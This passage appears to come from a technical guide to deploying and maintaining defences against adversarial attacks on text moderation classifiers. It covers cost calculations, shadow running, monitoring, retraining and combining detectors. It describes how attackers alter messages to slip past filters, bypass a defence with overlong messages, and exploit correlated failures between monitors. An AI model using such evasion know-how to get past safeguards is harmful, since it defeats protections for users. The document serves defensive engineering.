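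To set a baseline, staff read 10,000 random messages and find 50 that someone has altered to get past the filter. This suggests that about 0.5% of traffic (plausibly 0.36% to 0.64%) is adversarial, or about 5,000 messages a day. In the company's own tests, the rewriter lowers accuracy on clean text by 0.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 30 points.

The rewriter would therefore correct 1,500 errors a day on adversarial messages and add 1,990 errors on the other 995,000 messages. If all errors are equally serious, the break-even share is 0.66% and the company should not use the rewriter. But a missed attack exposes users to abuse, which the company judges three times as serious as an ordinary error. The break-even share then falls to 0.22%, below the whole plausible range, so the rewriter is worth trying.

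**Shadow running.** For two weeks, the company sends a copy of every message through the rewriter and records the new label, but users still get the old one. The two labels differ on about 7,500 messages a day. Staff check 750 of these and find that the old label was right on 400 and the new one on 350, including 150 attacks. At these rates, the rewriter adds 4,000 errors a day and corrects 3,500, including 1,500 on attacks, which agrees with the baseline tests. Checking 750 random messages would have been much less informative, because only about six would have had different labels.

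Running at full volume also shows whether the company has enough processors. A million messages a day is about 12 a second, but the rate may reach 35 a second in the busiest minute. ATINTER takes 95 milliseconds per message, so one processor handles about 10 a second, and the company needs four to avoid a queue at the peak.

A shadow run can also correct a threshold set on public data. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but both refused a smaller share of real traffic. A shadow run cannot show how attackers will respond, because attackers never see the new labels, so the company still has to attack the defended system itself.

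**Limited release.** The company then turns the rewriter on for 1% of accounts. It assigns whole accounts rather than random messages so that an attacker can't resend a message until it reaches the undefended classifier. This group sends about 10,000 messages a day, including perhaps 50 attacks, and the rewriter would stop only about 15 more of them. Those 15 are too few to measure protection quickly, but 10,000 messages are enough to reveal crashes, delays and complaints. If nothing goes wrong, the company extends the release to 10% of accounts, then half, then all.

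The company also has to decide what to do when the rewriter takes too long. Classifying the original message keeps the service running, but an attacker could then bypass the defence by sending very long messages. Limiting message length and holding timed-out messages for review prevents most of these bypasses.

**Monitoring.** Each day, the company records how many labels the rewriter changes, how many messages time out and how many appeals against removal succeed. It also labels 2,000 random messages a week. When accuracy is near 95%, chance alone can change measured accuracy by 1.4 points from one week to the next, so the sample will reveal only large failures. The rate of changed labels gives a much more sensitive warning.

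Attackers who search for a working message also leave traces. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so the company looks for runs of near-identical messages and limits how many an account can send. For generative models, NIST also suggests banning malicious users, hiding detailed scores and restricting total queries. These steps help here too, but they can inconvenience legitimate customers, and an attacker may spread queries across many accounts.

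**Rollback.** Before release, the company writes down the conditions for turning the rewriter off, such as the rate of changed labels doubling within a day or the slowest 1% of messages taking more than half a second. Bypassing the rewriter restores the old service and its weaknesses, so returning to an earlier version of the rewriter is safer if that version worked well. The company then reclassifies the messages that the faulty version handled.

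### Keeping the module up to date

An operator should store the classifier, tokeniser, module, thresholds and any prompts together as one numbered release, since a change to any of them can alter the results. Someone who rents a model may not hear about every update, but can check for changes by sending the same 1,000 texts each night and comparing the labels.

Modules inside a model generally work with only one version of it. If a new model has vectors of a different length, PlugAT's stored vectors will not fit. Even if the lengths match, further training changes the hidden states that a probe or density detector was fitted to. The operator has to retrain such modules, or at least set them up again, for each new version.

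A rewriter is easier to move between classifiers because its output is ordinary text. But moving it may still raise the break-even share, even if some protection remains. The table applies the formula to the published transfer tests for ATINTER and for Zheng and colleagues' PlugAT.

| Module | Moved to | Clean loss (points) | Gain under attack (points) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
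| ATINTER for BERT on SST-2 | RoBERTa, same task | 0.4 | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| ATINTER for BERT on SST-2 | ALBERT, same task | 0.7 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| ATINTER for BERT on SST-2 | BERT on AG's News | 1.1 | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| ATINTER for BERT on SST-2 | BERT on MNLI | 0.3 | 1.7 | 15.0 |
| PlugAT for SST-2 | BERT on IMDB | 0.4 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| PlugAT for IMDB | BERT on SST-2 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 16.9 |

On AG's News, the break-even share is 8.0% with the borrowed rewriter and 0.4% with one trained for the task. The paper gives two clean scores for the undefended classifier, and using the higher one would raise the 8.0% to 12.5%. Few services would receive enough attacks to justify the borrowed rewriter unless missed attacks were very harmful.

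Several events should prompt the operator to retrain the module or consider doing so:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The operator installs a new version of the classifier | Retrain internal modules. Retest a rewriter, and retrain it if the break-even share is now too high. |
| Reviewers find a new kind of alteration that fools the defended system | Add examples to the training data, then test the new module on older attacks too. |
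| The module changes more labels on clean text | Look for new slang or topics, and retrain on recent clean messages. |
| Scheduled attacks succeed more often than the agreed limit | Retrain, or try another kind of module. |
| The company changes its definition of abuse | Update the classifier first, then retest or retrain the module. |

Retraining the same design may not be enough. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe 100 times with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. This usually lowered the weighted test error by only about 0.003 compared with a typical seed, while the gap between the best design and a simple linear probe was 0.039. Training on new data can also take many more resources. In their work, training a probe on very long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Whatever the operator changes, the new module should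 go through shadow running before it replaces the old one.

### Combining modules

Two modules protect better than one only if they fail on different texts. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and flag 2% of clean texts, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed (%) | Clean texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 20 | 2 |
| Flag if either detector does | 4 | 3.96 |
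| Flag only if both do | 36 | 0.04 |

In the moderation service, flagging every message that either detector flags would cut missed attacks from 1,000 to 200 a day but raise false alarms from 19,900 to about 39,400. If the second detector missed half of the attacks that the first one missed, 500 would get through instead of 200, possibly with almost as many false alarms.

Modules with similar designs or training data are likely to fail on the same inputs. NIST warns that a language model used as a detector may share failures with the model it monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, although all three were trained on similar data. Pairing a classifier with the probe also reduced successful attacks more than pairing the two classifiers, and needed less computation. The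 researchers chose the mix for each pair using the test data, so all the pairs may look slightly better than they would on new attacks.

When modules run one after another, their delays add up, while modules running in parallel take as long as the slowest. A cascade keeps the average delay low by sending only flagged messages to the slower module. If a detector takes 20 milliseconds and sends 5% of messages to a rewriter that takes 80, the average added delay is 24 milliseconds, but flagged messages wait 100.

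A cascade can also reduce the clean loss. Suppose the moderation service adds a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean messages, and rewrites only flagged messages. The gain under attack falls from 30 points to about 27, which still corrects 1,350 errors a day. If rewriting lowers accuracy on flagged clean messages by 1 point, it adds about 500 errors, so the cascade is worthwhile even if all errors count equally. But if the detector flags exactly the unusual messages that the rewriter spoils, the cascade still adds all 1,990 errors. The company can test for this during shadow running by checking flagged clean messages separately.

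The order of the modules also matters. A detector placed after a rewriter may find nothing, because the rewriter has removed the odd words it looks for. A module trained on original messages may do worse on rewritten ones. An operator should therefore test the full combination, then remove one module at a time and keep only those that improve the result enough to justify running them.

### What companies have published about live systems

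The most detailed first-hand accounts come from Anthropic and Google and are about chatbots. Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic, but used recruited attackers to test how well its defence protected the model. Google measured error rates on prepared datasets, some of them built from user traffic.

The reported computing overhead of defences varies by system. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites an Anthropic estimate that its newer safeguards add roughly 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. It also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using activity in the public version of its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI says requires significant computation.

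These accounts don't give the loss of accuracy on clean text, the share of adversarial traffic or the rollback rate for a spam or moderation classifier with a plug-in defence. The papers on PlugAT, ATINTER and PURE don't either, because their results come from public test collections. The operator of such a service therefore has to get the figures for the break-even calculation from its own shadow run and attack tests.
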